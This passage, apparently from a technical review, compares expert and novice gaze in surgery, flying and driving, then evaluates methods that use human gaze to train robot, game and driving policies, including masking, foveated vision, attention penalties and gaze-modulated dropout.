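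It is also unclear whether people need to look where experts look to perform as well as they do. Liu, Donaldson and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Expert Gaze Pattern in Laparoscopic Surgery Requires More than Behavioral Training*, compared three surgeons with five complete novices on a standard exercise: moving six plastic objects from one set of pegs to another and back, passing each between two instruments in mid-air. After almost three hours of practice over two weeks, the novices' time per object had fallen from 11.1 to 5.2 seconds, close to the surgeons' 4.4, but their gaze had barely changed. They mostly watched the object they were moving and spent 9.3% of their dwell time on the peg where it was going, compared with 22.5% for the surgeons.

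The novices' final performance was still about 18% slower than the surgeons'. Liu and colleagues treat the two groups as equivalent because the difference was not statistically significant, but a test with eight people can easily miss a real difference. Looking ahead may explain some of the gap. Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), quoted in *Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Surgical Training*, found that medical students looked ahead more often in their most proficient trials. Still, Liu's novices reached most of a surgeon's speed without a surgeon's gaze, so a machine might too.

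### Pilots

In *Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots’ expertise* (Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse, 2021), 16 airline pilots with at least 1,600 flight hours and 16 novices from an aerospace engineering school, who had no real flight experience, landed a simulated Airbus A320 by hand three times. The pilots held their speed and rate of descent more accurately. Their looks were shorter, averaging 1.1 seconds against the novices’ 1.51, and more frequent, at 188 per landing against 137.5. A classifier given only the probabilities of moving from one instrument to another distinguished the groups with about 92% accuracy.

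The pilots' scanning was less regular than the novices', the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The pilots' transition entropy was 1.56 bits and the novices' was 1.22, which is roughly like choosing the next instrument from 2.9 equally likely options rather than 2.3. The novices looked mostly at the main flight display, while the pilots shifted their gaze between more parts of the cockpit.

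These results separate airline pilots from people who can't fly, but they don't show whether gaze separates excellent pilots from adequate ones. *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences* (Fu, Peña and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that comparison by grouping 36 pilots according to how well they flew. Each made one simulated instrument approach to Seattle in a small Cessna, with cloud down to 400 feet. On a score based on the US regulator's tolerances for course, height and speed, 22 succeeded and 14 failed.

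Before the final approach, the successful pilots directed 23% of their fixations at the altimeter and vertical-speed display, compared with 17% for the others, and 1% at the view outside, compared with 7%. On the final approach, the groups did not differ significantly in where they looked. The order in which they looked at things seemed to differ, but Fu and colleagues present those sequences as descriptive patterns, not as validated markers of good scanning.

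A pilot who is losing track of the approach may well start looking out of the window, so the extra looks outside could be a result of flying badly as much as a cause. They were also unhelpful only because low cloud left nothing to see. Lounis and colleagues cite a taxiing study in which expert pilots looked outside more than novices. A controller that learned from Fu's pilots that experts ignore the window would be dangerous if it applied that rule on a taxiway.

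### Teaching novices to look where experts look

Comparisons like these can't show whether expert gaze helps anyone learn. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 30 medical trainees who had no laparoscopic experience, randomly divided into three groups of ten. The trainees had to touch ten flashing balls in a simulator with the tip of the matching instrument.

The gaze group watched a video of an expert doing the task, with a cursor marking where the expert was looking, and received coaching on their own gaze. The movement group watched the same video without the cursor and received coaching on moving the tool smoothly and directly. The third group practised freely and could see their scores. After ten attempts, everyone took a test, then repeated the task while counting how many times a particular sound played.

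| Training | Fall in completion time after training | Change in time when also counting sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 55% | Almost none |
| Movement | 32% | 22% slower |
| Free practice | 39% | 8% slower |

Based on the test statistics that Wilson and colleagues report, the type of training accounted for about 32% of the variation in completion times on the plain test and 49% when trainees were also counting, both large effects. The gaze group's lead over free practice narrowly missed statistical significance on the plain test (p = 0.057) and reached it only with the counting task (p = 0.03). Its lead over movement training was clear in both conditions, but coaching people to think about their movements may have worsened their performance.

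Later experiments by the same research group are consistent with this. In *Cheating experience*, Vine, Masters and colleagues (2012) gave some of 27 novices software that highlighted the key places on the screen. After 50 practice attempts, those novices were faster and made fewer errors than novices who had practised freely, and they kept this advantage under social pressure.

Vine, Chaytor and colleagues (2013), in *Gaze training improves the retention and transfer of laparoscopic technical skills*, had 36 medical students practise picking up balls and dropping them in a cup. The half who received gaze training were 28% faster than the other half straight after training (an effect of 1.46 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large) and 49% faster a month later (1.16). On a two-handed cutting task that neither group had practised, the difference was not significant at first, but a month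 later the gaze-trained students were about 69 seconds faster (1.29). The comparison group received no instruction, so some of the benefit may come from having been taught something, rather than from the gaze training in particular.

In the 2011 experiment, two groups saw the same demonstration, one with the expert's gaze and one without, and the group with the gaze did better. This comparison is the experiment's most relevant detail for machine learning because it is close to adding gaze to a fixed set of recordings. The result makes it more plausible that gaze can help a learner get more out of a demonstration.

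The likely mechanism gives much less reason to expect the same benefit in a neural network. Wilson and colleagues suggest that concentrating on one target frees attention for other things, which would explain why the advantage grew when trainees had to count sounds. A neural network receives the whole image at once, so it doesn't have to choose between watching the tool and watching the ball. Gaze training also made trainees faster without measurably shortening their tools' paths relative to the other groups.

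A further problem is that the highlighting software in the 2013 experiment did not need an expert's gaze. It darkened everything except the next ball or the cup, using positions that someone had programmed in. In a task this orderly, anyone can write down the rule "look at the next target", and an object detector could apply it for a robot. Recorded gaze would be more useful where nobody can say in advance what the next target is. Wilson and colleagues say that their task was simple and that gaze training remains untested on tasks requiring clinical judgement.

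### Attention without gaze, and gaze without attention

A pilot's skill may depend partly on covert attention, which eye trackers cannot detect. Brams and colleagues showed 24 pilots and 26 non-pilots video clips of a cockpit in which one of six instruments might freeze. The pilots detected more failures. They spent more time looking at the areas between the instruments, probably because peripheral vision let them follow several dials at once from there. Attention regularisation on these recordings would push a model's attention towards those blank areas of the panel.

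*SurgGaze* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that expert surgeons watch the tissue and keep track of their tools with peripheral vision. A training term that rewards attention to the tissue alone would discourage a model from attending to the tools, even though the surgeon tracks both.

The opposite failure is to look at something without registering it. *Drivers’ Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions* describes an experiment in which people watched clips of a car approaching a junction and pressed a button when they thought it was safe to pull out. Experienced car drivers looked at oncoming motorcycles for much less time than novices or drivers who also rode motorcycles did. The researchers suggested that the experienced drivers expected cars and looked away before realising they had seen a motorcycle. The drivers who also rode did best on every measure.

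Lounis and colleagues interpret short looks as a sign that pilots read their instruments efficiently, but in the junction experiment, short looks may have been a sign that drivers were not seeing what they looked at. Gaze recordings alone cannot distinguish the two, so researchers need a separate measure of performance before deciding whose gaze to copy. Years of experience are a poor substitute for that measure, because experience may have made those drivers' gaze worse.

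People also use their eyes to monitor their own hands. Although the surgeons in Liu's study looked ahead, they still spent about 60% of their dwell time on things other than the next peg and the next object, mainly the object they were moving. Some of that looking guides the movement, and some only confirms that the grip is holding. A robot with sensors in its gripper may not need to check its grip visually.

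It is also unclear which expert a model should follow. Fu and colleagues point out that US guidance for instrument flying doesn't prescribe a fixed order for checking the instruments. Before the final approach, the successful pilots' most common scan pattern made up only 4.3% of all the patterns counted. It went from the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, to the altimeter and vertical-speed display and back. Some of this variety must come from individual pilots adapting to events, and some probably comes from differences between pilots. Lounis and colleagues cite a survey of 931 pilots, most of whom wanted a better description of what a standard scan is. A model trained on the average of many good pilots' gaze could learn a scan that none of them uses.

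### When the tracker is wrong by more than an artery

Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of eye-tracking glasses in a simulated operating room. Fourteen volunteers stood 1.2 metres from a surgical screen and followed the tip of a tool with their eyes in recorded operations. The average error was 310 pixels with Pupil Labs Neon glasses and 583 with Tobii Pro Glasses 2. The cystic artery, which a surgeon must identify correctly when removing a gallbladder, is about 200 pixels wide on the same screen. The Neon's error was roughly 2.3°, worse than the 1.41° that Alecka and colleagues measured with the wearer's head on a chin rest. Some of the difference may come from viewers lagging behind a moving target.

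Much of the error was systematic and changed steadily with the target's position on the screen, so a linear formula could correct a good part of it. Fitting the formula requires moments when the true gaze position is known. Usually the wearer looks at nine fixed points, which is hard to arrange during an operation. Wang and colleagues instead use moments when the tool first touches tissue or is burning through it, assuming that the surgeon is then looking at the point of contact.

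The first test used 22 volunteers who were told which tool tip to follow. Average error fell from 319 pixels to 224 with the nine-point method and to 168 with the new one. Reaching 168 pixels took 7,712 calibration frames. With 150 frames spread across the screen, which a trained medical student can label in about 15 minutes, the error was 258 pixels, still more than the artery's width.

The group then recorded five surgeons during real gallbladder removals, using up to 157 labelled frames for each. To check the result, they asked the surgeons to say or point out where they were looking, and outlined those regions in the video. On average, 11% of gaze points fell inside the right region before correction and 86% after. For one surgeon, the figure rose from zero to 88%. A model trained on that surgeon's raw gaze would have been given the wrong location almost all the time. The correction has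 to be refitted for each surgeon, each time they put on the glasses, and for each standing position.

The method works because surgeons look at the tool tip when it touches tissue. Gaze therefore adds almost nothing to the video at those moments, since a program that tracked the tool tip would find the same spot. Gaze is more likely to add information when the surgeon looks away from the tool. In one case, the corrected gaze settled on a piece of tissue several seconds before the grasper reached it. At such moments researchers have no contact point to check the tracker against, so they have to rely on what the surgeon says or does next.

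## Training policies on where the demonstrator looked

Researchers can track a demonstrator's eyes while recording a task, but there is no gaze data when the robot works alone. Methods that use gaze to mask or blur the picture therefore need a second network to predict where a person would look. Attention regularisation uses gaze only during training, so the finished policy doesn't need it.

### Masking the picture

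Much of the early work used Atari video games. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2020) recorded four people playing 20 games for a total of 117 hours. Its desk-mounted eye tracker had an average error of 0.4°, much smaller than that of the glasses in the operating-room study.

The game waited at every frame until the player pressed a key. Without these pauses, at the usual 60 frames a second, a player who reacts after 287 milliseconds presses the key 17 frames late, so a cloned policy would learn to pair the action with the wrong frame. The pauses also gave players time to look around. In one complicated scene from the game Frostbite, a player took 1.16 seconds and several eye movements to choose a move.

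The players were amateurs, but in this slow mode they equalled or beat world records in eight of the games. Their gaze was therefore recorded during very good decisions, though it may differ from the gaze of an expert reacting in real time. The recording method also works only in environments that researchers can pause, as *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) points out, so it can't be used in a moving car.

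Zhang and colleagues used the recordings to test attention-guided imitation learning, a method from *AGIL* (2018). It has four steps:

1. Blur each recorded gaze point into a small spot. The result is a map of how likely the player was to look at each part of the picture.
2. Train a gaze network to predict that map from the last four frames of the game.
3. Multiply the current frame by the predicted map, pixel by pixel. The places where a player would probably look stay visible and the rest goes dark.
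4. Train the policy on both the whole frame and the masked one. Each goes through its own set of layers, and the policy averages the two outputs to choose one of 18 joystick actions.

The gaze network has to keep running while the policy plays. Given one pixel that the player looked at and one that they didn't, it ranks them correctly about 97% of the time.

Adding gaze raised the score in 19 of the 20 games. The average improvement was 115%, and the median was about 52%. Breakout accounts for nearly half of the average because its score rose from 1.3 to 16.1, an increase of more than 1,100%. The human players averaged 440 points in Breakout, so even the policy trained with gaze had barely learned the game.

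Gaze also made the policy better at predicting the player's next action, particularly in games with many relevant objects on the screen. This fits the idea that gaze shows which object the player is responding to. But better prediction did not reliably lead to better play. In Space Invaders, prediction accuracy rose by 9% but the score hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues compared their policy only with plain cloning. Saran and colleagues later found that part of the method's benefit came from its larger network. In their tests with 15 minutes of demonstrations per game, Zhang's method beat plain cloning by only 10% on average.

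Gaze may also be more useful at some moments than at others. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020) describes a policy with an extra network that learns when to apply the predicted gaze. Trained on the same four players' recordings, the policy performed better than plain cloning, the original masking method and a version that applied gaze at random moments. The random version is a good control for the timing, but not for whether the gaze had to come from a person.

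### Sharp vision in one place

Human eyes see fine detail only in a small central area, the fovea. *Look, Focus, Act* (Chuang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gave a robot similar vision. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset moved two robot arms with hand controllers and turned their head to move a third arm, which carried the camera. The headset recorded where on the camera image the operator was looking.

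The robot's policy used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and compares every patch with every other. Halving the number of patches cuts the comparisons to about a quarter. The ordinary version used 324 patches of equal size. The gaze-based version used 20, with small patches around the predicted gaze point and larger ones towards the edges. It then shrank the large patches to the size of the small ones, so the edges lost detail. The gaze-based version needed 94% less computation in the vision network.

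Chuang and colleagues tried two ways of predicting gaze. In the first, a separate network predicts the gaze point from a small copy of the image before the policy acts. In the second, the policy itself outputs the next gaze point together with the next arm movements. As a control, they also trained a policy on images divided into 20 patches of equal size, with no fine detail anywhere.

The table gives average success over six simulated tasks, such as threading a needle and pouring from a test tube. All the vision networks had some general training on images beforehand.

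| Policy | Patches | Familiar scenes | Scenes with distracting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal small patches | 324 | 69.5% | 45.3% |
| Equal large patches | 20 | 66.3% | 36.0% |
| Gaze from a separate network | 20 | 73.8% | 50.5% |
| Gaze planned as a movement | 20 | 62.7% | 50.2% |

The policy with a separate gaze network did better than the one with the same number of equal-sized patches, so concentrating detail in the right place clearly helped. The simulated figures are probably too high for all four policies, because Chuang and colleagues tested each policy at ten points during training and reported its best result.

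The real-robot tests included only the fully trained policies. Across two tasks, with and without distracting objects, the gaze-based policy succeeded in 75 of 200 trials and the ordinary one in 77. The gaze-based policy needed much less computation for vision.

The simulated tasks also revealed two weaknesses. When the robot had to hang a package on a small hook, the policy that planned its own gaze often failed to find the hook, which was in the blurred part of the image. It succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary policy. In the test-tube task, distracting objects could shift the separate network's predicted gaze to the wrong place, and success fell from 92% to 30%.

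None of these controls used a different way of choosing where to focus, such as an object detector. The gaze-based policies also received the predicted gaze coordinates as input, which may have helped even without the sharper image.

Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, also tried blurring everything away from the predicted gaze point. Average success on ten simulated tasks fell from 85.9% to 78.5%. They suspect the blur removed useful information about the surroundings, such as the shape of the table. Their main method avoids this problem by leaving the picture intact.

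### A penalty on the network's attention

Saran and colleagues developed an early version of this method for Atari. They took the activity in the policy's last image-processing layer, reduced it to a 21-by-21 map and scaled the cells to sum to one. During training, they penalised the policy according to how far this map differed from the player's gaze map.

Pani and colleagues use the same kind of penalty in GazeAct. Their loss is

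L = L_action + λ · D(G ‖ S), where D(G ‖ S) = Σⱼ Gⱼ ln(Gⱼ / Sⱼ)

L_action is the ordinary cloning loss. Gⱼ is the share of the demonstrator's gaze that fell on patch j of the image, and Sⱼ is the share of the policy's attention on that patch. The policy computes its attention by comparing each patch with a summary of the instruction, which might be "open the rice cooker". D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when G and S are identical and grows as they differ more.

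Suppose the image has four patches. The demonstrator looks mostly at the rice cooker's button, while the policy attends mostly to the bare table.

| Patch | Gaze G | Attention S | G ln(G / S) | G − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.075 | +0.5 |
| Lid | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.330 | +0.2 |
| Gripper | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.405 | 0 |

The divergence is 1.405, so with λ set to 0.001, the penalty adds about 0.0014 to the loss. If the policy's attention shifts to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the divergence falls to 0.109 and the penalty to about 0.0001.

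The last column shows how the penalty changes the policy. The policy gives each patch a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. The slope of the divergence with respect to a patch's score is S − G, so at each training step the penalty pushes that score in proportion to λ(G − S). Here it raises the scores of the button and lid and lowers the score of the table.

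The table contributes nothing to the sum, since nobody looked at it. Saran and colleagues argue that their version of the penalty therefore leaves a network free to use things the player noticed without looking at them, which is called covert attention. This is only partly true, because attention has to add up to one. Attention to the table leaves less for the button, so the penalty still reduces attention to the table. The divergence reaches zero only when the policy's attention matches the gaze exactly.

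In practice, λ is small, so the policy can still depart from the demonstrator's gaze. In both robot studies, a larger value removed the benefit or seriously hurt performance.

| λ | GazeAct, six real tasks | Pani and Yang, four sets of simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gaze) | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| 0.001 | 73.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 38.0% | 41.6% |

At λ = 10, the penalty in the example would be 14, so training would mostly teach the policy to copy gaze rather than act correctly. Anyone applying the method to a new robot would need to find a suitable λ, and testing each value takes another training run. Saran and colleagues likewise list the amount of tuning as a limitation of their method.

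On Atari, their penalty improved on plain cloning in 19 of 20 games with 15 minutes of demonstrations and in all 20 with 300 minutes. They also added it to T-REX, a method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. The average gain there was 390%, but the standard error was 204 percentage points and five games did not improve, so the average is a poor guide to the gain in any one game.

The Atari policies were small networks that learned each game from scratch. A modern robot policy starts with knowledge learned from a huge number of images and may already be good at finding relevant objects, in which case gaze data would help it less.

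### Gaze in pretrained robot policies

GazeAct tested this on a real robot. Each of 20 participants demonstrated 40 tasks 15 times, giving 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each. Pani and colleagues trained π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, with and without the gaze penalty. Over 18 tasks, with 100 trials per task for each policy, average success was 58.6% with the penalty and 48.1% without it.

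The policy trained with gaze did better on all 18 tasks, with gains ranging from 3 percentage points for hammering a nail to 25 for putting a cup on a plate. Most of the differences on single tasks are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gain on every task. The penalty also helped OpenVLA, a different pretrained model, raising its average success on six tasks from 45.2% to 55.7%.

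In Pani and colleagues' comparison with generic targets, described earlier, a target that spread attention evenly made the policy worse than no gaze on all six tasks, and a central target made it worse on five. On every task, gaze from the ready-made predictor beat no gaze, and real gaze beat predicted gaze. Real gaze led to 38 more successes than predicted gaze, in 600 trials each. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance if the trials were independent, but this estimate doesn't account for any variation between training runs.

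The gaze could also come from people who watched the task rather than performed it. For LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks, participants only watched recorded demonstrations on a screen. Training on their gaze raised the average success rate from 57.9% to 69.6%. Several observers could also watch the same demonstration.

Pani and Yang tested the penalty on existing robot demonstrations, using the same ready-made gaze predictor instead of recording the demonstrators' eyes. In LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot has to pick up a bowl from one of ten places, average success rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. The penalty seems to have worked as intended, since the ten patches the policy attended to most contained 51% of the predicted gaze with the penalty and 19% without it.

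The improvement was far from uniform, though. The policy without gaze won on two of the ten tasks:

| Where the bowl was | Without gaze | With predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|
| On a cookie box | 100% | 91.3% |
| In a cabinet drawer | 80% | 73.3% |
| On a wooden cabinet | 70.3% | 100% |
| Next to a plate | 50% | 100% |

Four other tasks showed no difference. One task, the bowl next to the plate, accounts for about half of the average gain. In one failure, the policy's attention fell on the cabinet handle instead of the bowl, and Pani and Yang think a better gaze predictor could help in such cases.

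The controls show that the choice of gaze predictor matters a lot. The successful predictor was trained on first-person videos of people doing things with their hands, and it uses several frames to predict where gaze will go. DeepGaze, which works from single images, gave 86.3%, almost the same as no gaze. Spreading attention evenly gave 57.1%. These results are good evidence that the policy benefited from the location of the gaze and not just from the extra penalty.

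Pani and Yang also recorded people watching videos of the simulated tasks and used their gaze to try to improve the predictor. The resulting policy scored 94.8%, slightly below the 95.5% it reached with the original predictor. In GazeAct, however, real gaze worked clearly better than predicted gaze. One reason may be that GazeAct used the recorded gaze directly, while Pani and Yang used it only to adjust a predictor. The simulated tasks also left little room for improvement, since the policy already succeeded every time on seven of the ten.

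The benefit persisted under several kinds of disturbance. With altered lighting, the policy trained with gaze succeeded 89.1% of the time in LIBERO-Spatial, compared with 77.2% for the policy trained without it. With one camera switched off, the success rates were 64.3% and 56.3%. Pani and Yang also report gains of 8 to 12 percentage points on three real-robot tasks, although they write in the supplement that they have not yet evaluated the method on a physical robot.

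### When gaze makes a policy worse

The pick-and-place experiments in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* are a strong reason not to assume from GazeAct's success that recording gaze is always worth trying. Eight people put a fork or spoon in a cup or on a knife rest in each of four ways: with their own hands, with a hand-held robot gripper, with a robot arm that they moved directly, and with a pair of robot arms, one of which copied the other from a distance.

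The researchers trained a separate gaze predictor on the recordings from each device. They then applied all four predictors to the same set of robot demonstrations and replaced the parts of each image away from the predicted gaze point with an abstract pattern. This design is informative because the recorded actions stay the same and only the source of the gaze changes. The finished policies received ordinary images when they ran.

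The table shows the number of successes in 16 trials of picking up a fork and placing it in a cup. The unfamiliar scenes contained extra objects.

| Source of gaze | Pick, familiar | Place, familiar | Pick, unfamiliar | Place, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 7 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Own hands | 12 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Hand-held gripper | 12 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Arm moved directly | 6 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
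| Arm controlled from a distance | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Gaze from people using their own hands helped in all four conditions. Gaze from people controlling an arm at a distance badly hurt performance, even though the demonstrations were made that way. Sixteen trials is a small sample, but a fall from 15 successes to 3 is too large to dismiss as chance.

People who control a robot arm from a distance can't feel where it is, which helps explain why the demonstrators watched the gripper. The researchers suggest that errors in predicting gaze may also have contributed to the failures, because gaze that keeps switching between several things is harder to predict.

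The operators in GazeAct controlled their robot through a similar pair of arms, but their gaze helped. They watched the robot's own camera images and could switch to a close-up from the wrist, while the people in the pick-and-place study watched the arm from a distance. The training methods also differ in how much harm bad gaze data can do. If the demonstrator is looking at the gripper, replacing the surroundings may remove the cup from the image, while a penalty with λ = 0.001 leaves it there. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these differences mattered most.

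The researchers asked people to look at the object and then at its destination, and this simple instruction shifted gaze towards the relevant objects with every device. However, gaze recorded under that instruction mostly reflects the researchers' rule, which an object detector could follow without an eye tracker.

### Learning where to look from the task itself

A robot can also learn where to look without human gaze data. In *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) built a camera that turns like an eyeball and trained it together with a robot arm. They filmed each demonstration with a 360° camera so they could reconstruct what the mechanical eye would have seen when pointed in any direction.

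Two policies then learned together. The arm's policy learned by behaviour cloning to reproduce the demonstrated movements from the eye's view. The eye's policy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose as the arm's predicted path got closer to the demonstrator's. For example, the prediction would be more accurate when the eye looked at the towel the arm had to pick up than when it looked at the table leg.

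The mechanical eye learned to search for a towel that was out of view and then turn to the bucket where the towel had to go. The robot succeeded in putting an eraser on a shelf 60% of the time with the eye, against 100% for a policy that used a camera on the robot's wrist. When the researchers moved the shelf after the robot had picked up the eraser, it succeeded 100% of the time with the eye and 10% with the wrist camera, which couldn't search for the shelf.

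Before the main training, the researchers trained the eye to find objects they had chosen. Without this step, the eye still learned to search, and its average success on the towel task was 62% instead of 72%, a difference within the margin of error.

The eye's main reward depends only on demonstrated actions, so in these tasks the actions contained enough information to work out where to look, much as the argument about unlimited demonstrations predicts. Saran and colleagues had found something similar in six Atari games. They compared predictions of human gaze with the attention of agents that had learned the games by reinforcement learning, without any human data. In every game, the agent's attention matched the gaze predicted for that game better than the gaze predicted for any of the other five.

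Human gaze data could still make training faster. Kerr and colleagues report that training the two policies together takes much longer than ordinary cloning, and that the robot sometimes learned a poor strategy. If the eye looked left and found no towel, the arm might grasp at an average position on the right before the eye had looked there. Training the eye on recordings of a person looking for the towel might have discouraged this. Kerr and colleagues compared their system with fixed and wrist-mounted cameras, but not with an eye trained on human gaze, so it is unclear which kind of eye would work better.

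### Whose gaze the policies learned from

These studies vary widely in how rigorously they tested what human gaze contributed. None recruited people with professional skill at the task.

| Study | Source of gaze | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Four amateur players with excellent scores in paused games | Plain cloning |
| *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* | The same players | Plain cloning; the earlier masking method; gaze applied at random moments |
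| Saran and colleagues | The same players | Plain cloning; a larger network without gaze; a map of movement on the screen; two earlier gaze methods |
| Chuang and colleagues | Operators of unstated skill | Equal small patches; equal large patches |
| Pani and Yang | A gaze predictor | No gaze; even attention; a still-image predictor; a predictor adjusted with observers' gaze |
| Pani and colleagues | 20 operators of unstated skill | No gaze; even attention; central attention; a gaze predictor |
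| *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* | Eight people per set of devices, about half of all participants new to such devices | No gaze; gaze from other devices |
| Kerr and colleagues | None | Fixed and wrist-mounted cameras; an eye with uniform sharpness |

The lack of experts may not matter much for everyday tasks, because almost anyone knows to look at a cup before picking it up. But controlling a robot arm from a distance is a different skill, and before recording began, participants in the pick-and-place study only had to complete the task without dropping anything. They tended to watch the gripper, much as the novice surgeons followed the tip of the tool.

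The gaze data may therefore have been harmful partly because the operators were inexperienced, and not only because of the device. If so, operators with hundreds of hours of practice might look at the cup more and provide much better training data. Repeating the experiment with them and the same device would directly test whether expert gaze is more useful for training than a beginner's.

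## Gaze-trained controllers in driving, flying and surgery

Few of the gaze-trained controllers in driving, flying and surgery learned from people whose skill had been tested, although practised people should be easier to find in these fields than among operators of robot arms. Most of these controllers have run only in simulators.

### Dropout shaped by a driver's gaze

Dropout is a common training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. It normally treats every part of an image alike. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, made it depend on where the driver was looking:

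probability of keeping a value = (1 − d) + d · G

Here G is the value of the gaze map at that place, from 0 to 1, and d is the highest dropout rate. With d = 0.7, which worked best, the network keeps everything at the centre of the driver's gaze but only 30% of the values where the driver wasn't looking. Because values from the surroundings are often dropped at random, the network learns to rely on them less.

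The drivers, whose skill is unstated, used a steering wheel and pedal in TORCS, a highway simulator. The controller learned from about 40,000 images of two tracks. On those tracks, its steering predictions were about as accurate with ordinary dropout as with gaze. On three new tracks, predicted gaze reduced its error by 23.5% and the driver's real gaze reduced it by 28.3%, compared with ordinary dropout at its best rate. When the controller steered the simulated car itself, predicted gaze increased the average distance between infractions by 58.5%.

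Chen and colleagues also tested a fixed spot in the middle of the image. Both kinds of gaze beat it on the new tracks, so the benefit did not come simply from favouring the centre.

Like the masking methods, this one has to predict gaze while driving, and a wrong prediction could weaken the signal from something important. The researchers also had to switch by hand between a network for lane following and another for overtaking.

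### GABRIL and misleading scenes

GABRIL, the method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, uses gaze only in training. It adds a penalty to the cloning loss:

L = L(π) + λ · (1/NM) Σᵢ ‖φ(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ‖²

The image-processing layers ψ turn image oᵢ into many small maps of activity. The function φ averages the strength of that activity into one map and enlarges it to the size of the image. The penalty is the average squared difference between this map and the gaze map gᵢ, over N images of M pixels each. It rises when the layers are active where the person did not look, or inactive where the person looked.

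The gaze map also includes looks from earlier and later frames. Later looks are included because people often look at objects that are about to matter. In the driving experiments, a look's weight falls by a fifth with each frame of separation, so a look three frames away counts about half as much as the current one (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Long fixations build up into bright spots, while the rapid jumps between them mostly fade.

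Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy will ignore misleading features if the expert's gaze never responds to those features and the gaze map alone determines everything the policy's image layers pass on. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. Meeting the second would also make the policy useless. A driver looks at a traffic light whether it is red or green, so a policy that kept only the location of the gaze could not determine whether to stop, and the cloning loss has to preserve the light's colour.

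For Atari, the researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of play across 15 games. Plain cloning had scored poorly in early tests on Atari-HEAD, possibly because that dataset's players had performed less well than the record scores suggest, so the researchers made their own recordings. Like de Haan and colleagues, they also tested versions of the games that displayed the player's previous action on the screen.

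The table gives each method's average improvement over plain cloning. OREO, which uses no gaze, identifies objects in the image automatically and hides some of them at random during training.

| Method | Normal games | Previous action on screen |
|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | 22.7% | 32.7% |
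| GABRIL with OREO | 21.9% | 29.3% |

OREO, which uses no eye tracking, did as well as GABRIL in the normal games. GABRIL had a clear advantage only when the screen contained a misleading symbol, which is good evidence that gaze helps with causal confusion in particular. But the symbol still hurt GABRIL considerably. Averaged over the 15 games, it lowered GABRIL's score by about 22% from its normal level, compared with about 30% for plain cloning. Saran and colleagues had found a similar partial benefit with their own gaze penalty.

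For driving, the researchers used CARLA, an urban traffic simulator. They chose ten types of situation where misleading features seemed most likely to cause trouble, and recorded 20 drives in each, 71 minutes in total. They call the drivers experts, but the test was whether a drive reached its destination without a collision, which most licensed drivers could probably manage.

GABRIL's driving score, which combines route completion, collisions and other measures, was 8.2% higher than plain cloning's on familiar routes and 8.5% higher on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. As in GazeAct, gaze helped about equally in familiar and new conditions. The 76% improvement that the paper highlights for CARLA is how much larger GABRIL's gain was than the next best method's. For example, a gain of 8.5% is about 76% larger than a gain of 4.8%.

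These driving results are weaker evidence than the Atari results. The researchers trained each method eight times per Atari game but only once for CARLA, so some of the difference may be luck. They also left OREO out of the driving tests because it was slow to train, so the tests don't show that using gaze beats the strongest alternative that doesn't use gaze.

In one example on the GABRIL project page, a car prepares to turn left at a junction. The plain cloning policy's activity is concentrated on the traffic lights to the side, while GABRIL's, with the penalty, is concentrated on the oncoming cars and the light ahead.

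GABRIL may not need much eye tracking. In the two games Banayeeanzade and colleagues used to test this, it still performed reasonably well when only 20% of the recordings included gaze. A developer could therefore add a small set of gaze recordings to a large existing collection of drives recorded without gaze.

### Marking what matters instead of tracking eyes

Some recent research uses drivers' gaze to monitor the drivers. For example, *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) presents a method for identifying which object a driver is looking at, so that a car can check whether the driver is paying attention.

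*FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy on human judgements about what matters in a scene, collected without an eye tracker. Software first picks out risky scenes and suggests important objects. A human annotator then chooses one object and marks its position in the image. The policy learns to describe that object, point to it, state a plan and produce a path for the next four seconds.

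On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded traffic, the policy scored 88.9 out of 100, compared with 87.6 for a version that reasoned only in text. After reinforcement learning, the scores rose to 91.1 and 90.2. The gain over the text-only version is small, but only 13.1% of the training scenes had a human mark. Because the traffic is recorded, the benchmark doesn't test how other drivers would respond to the planned path.

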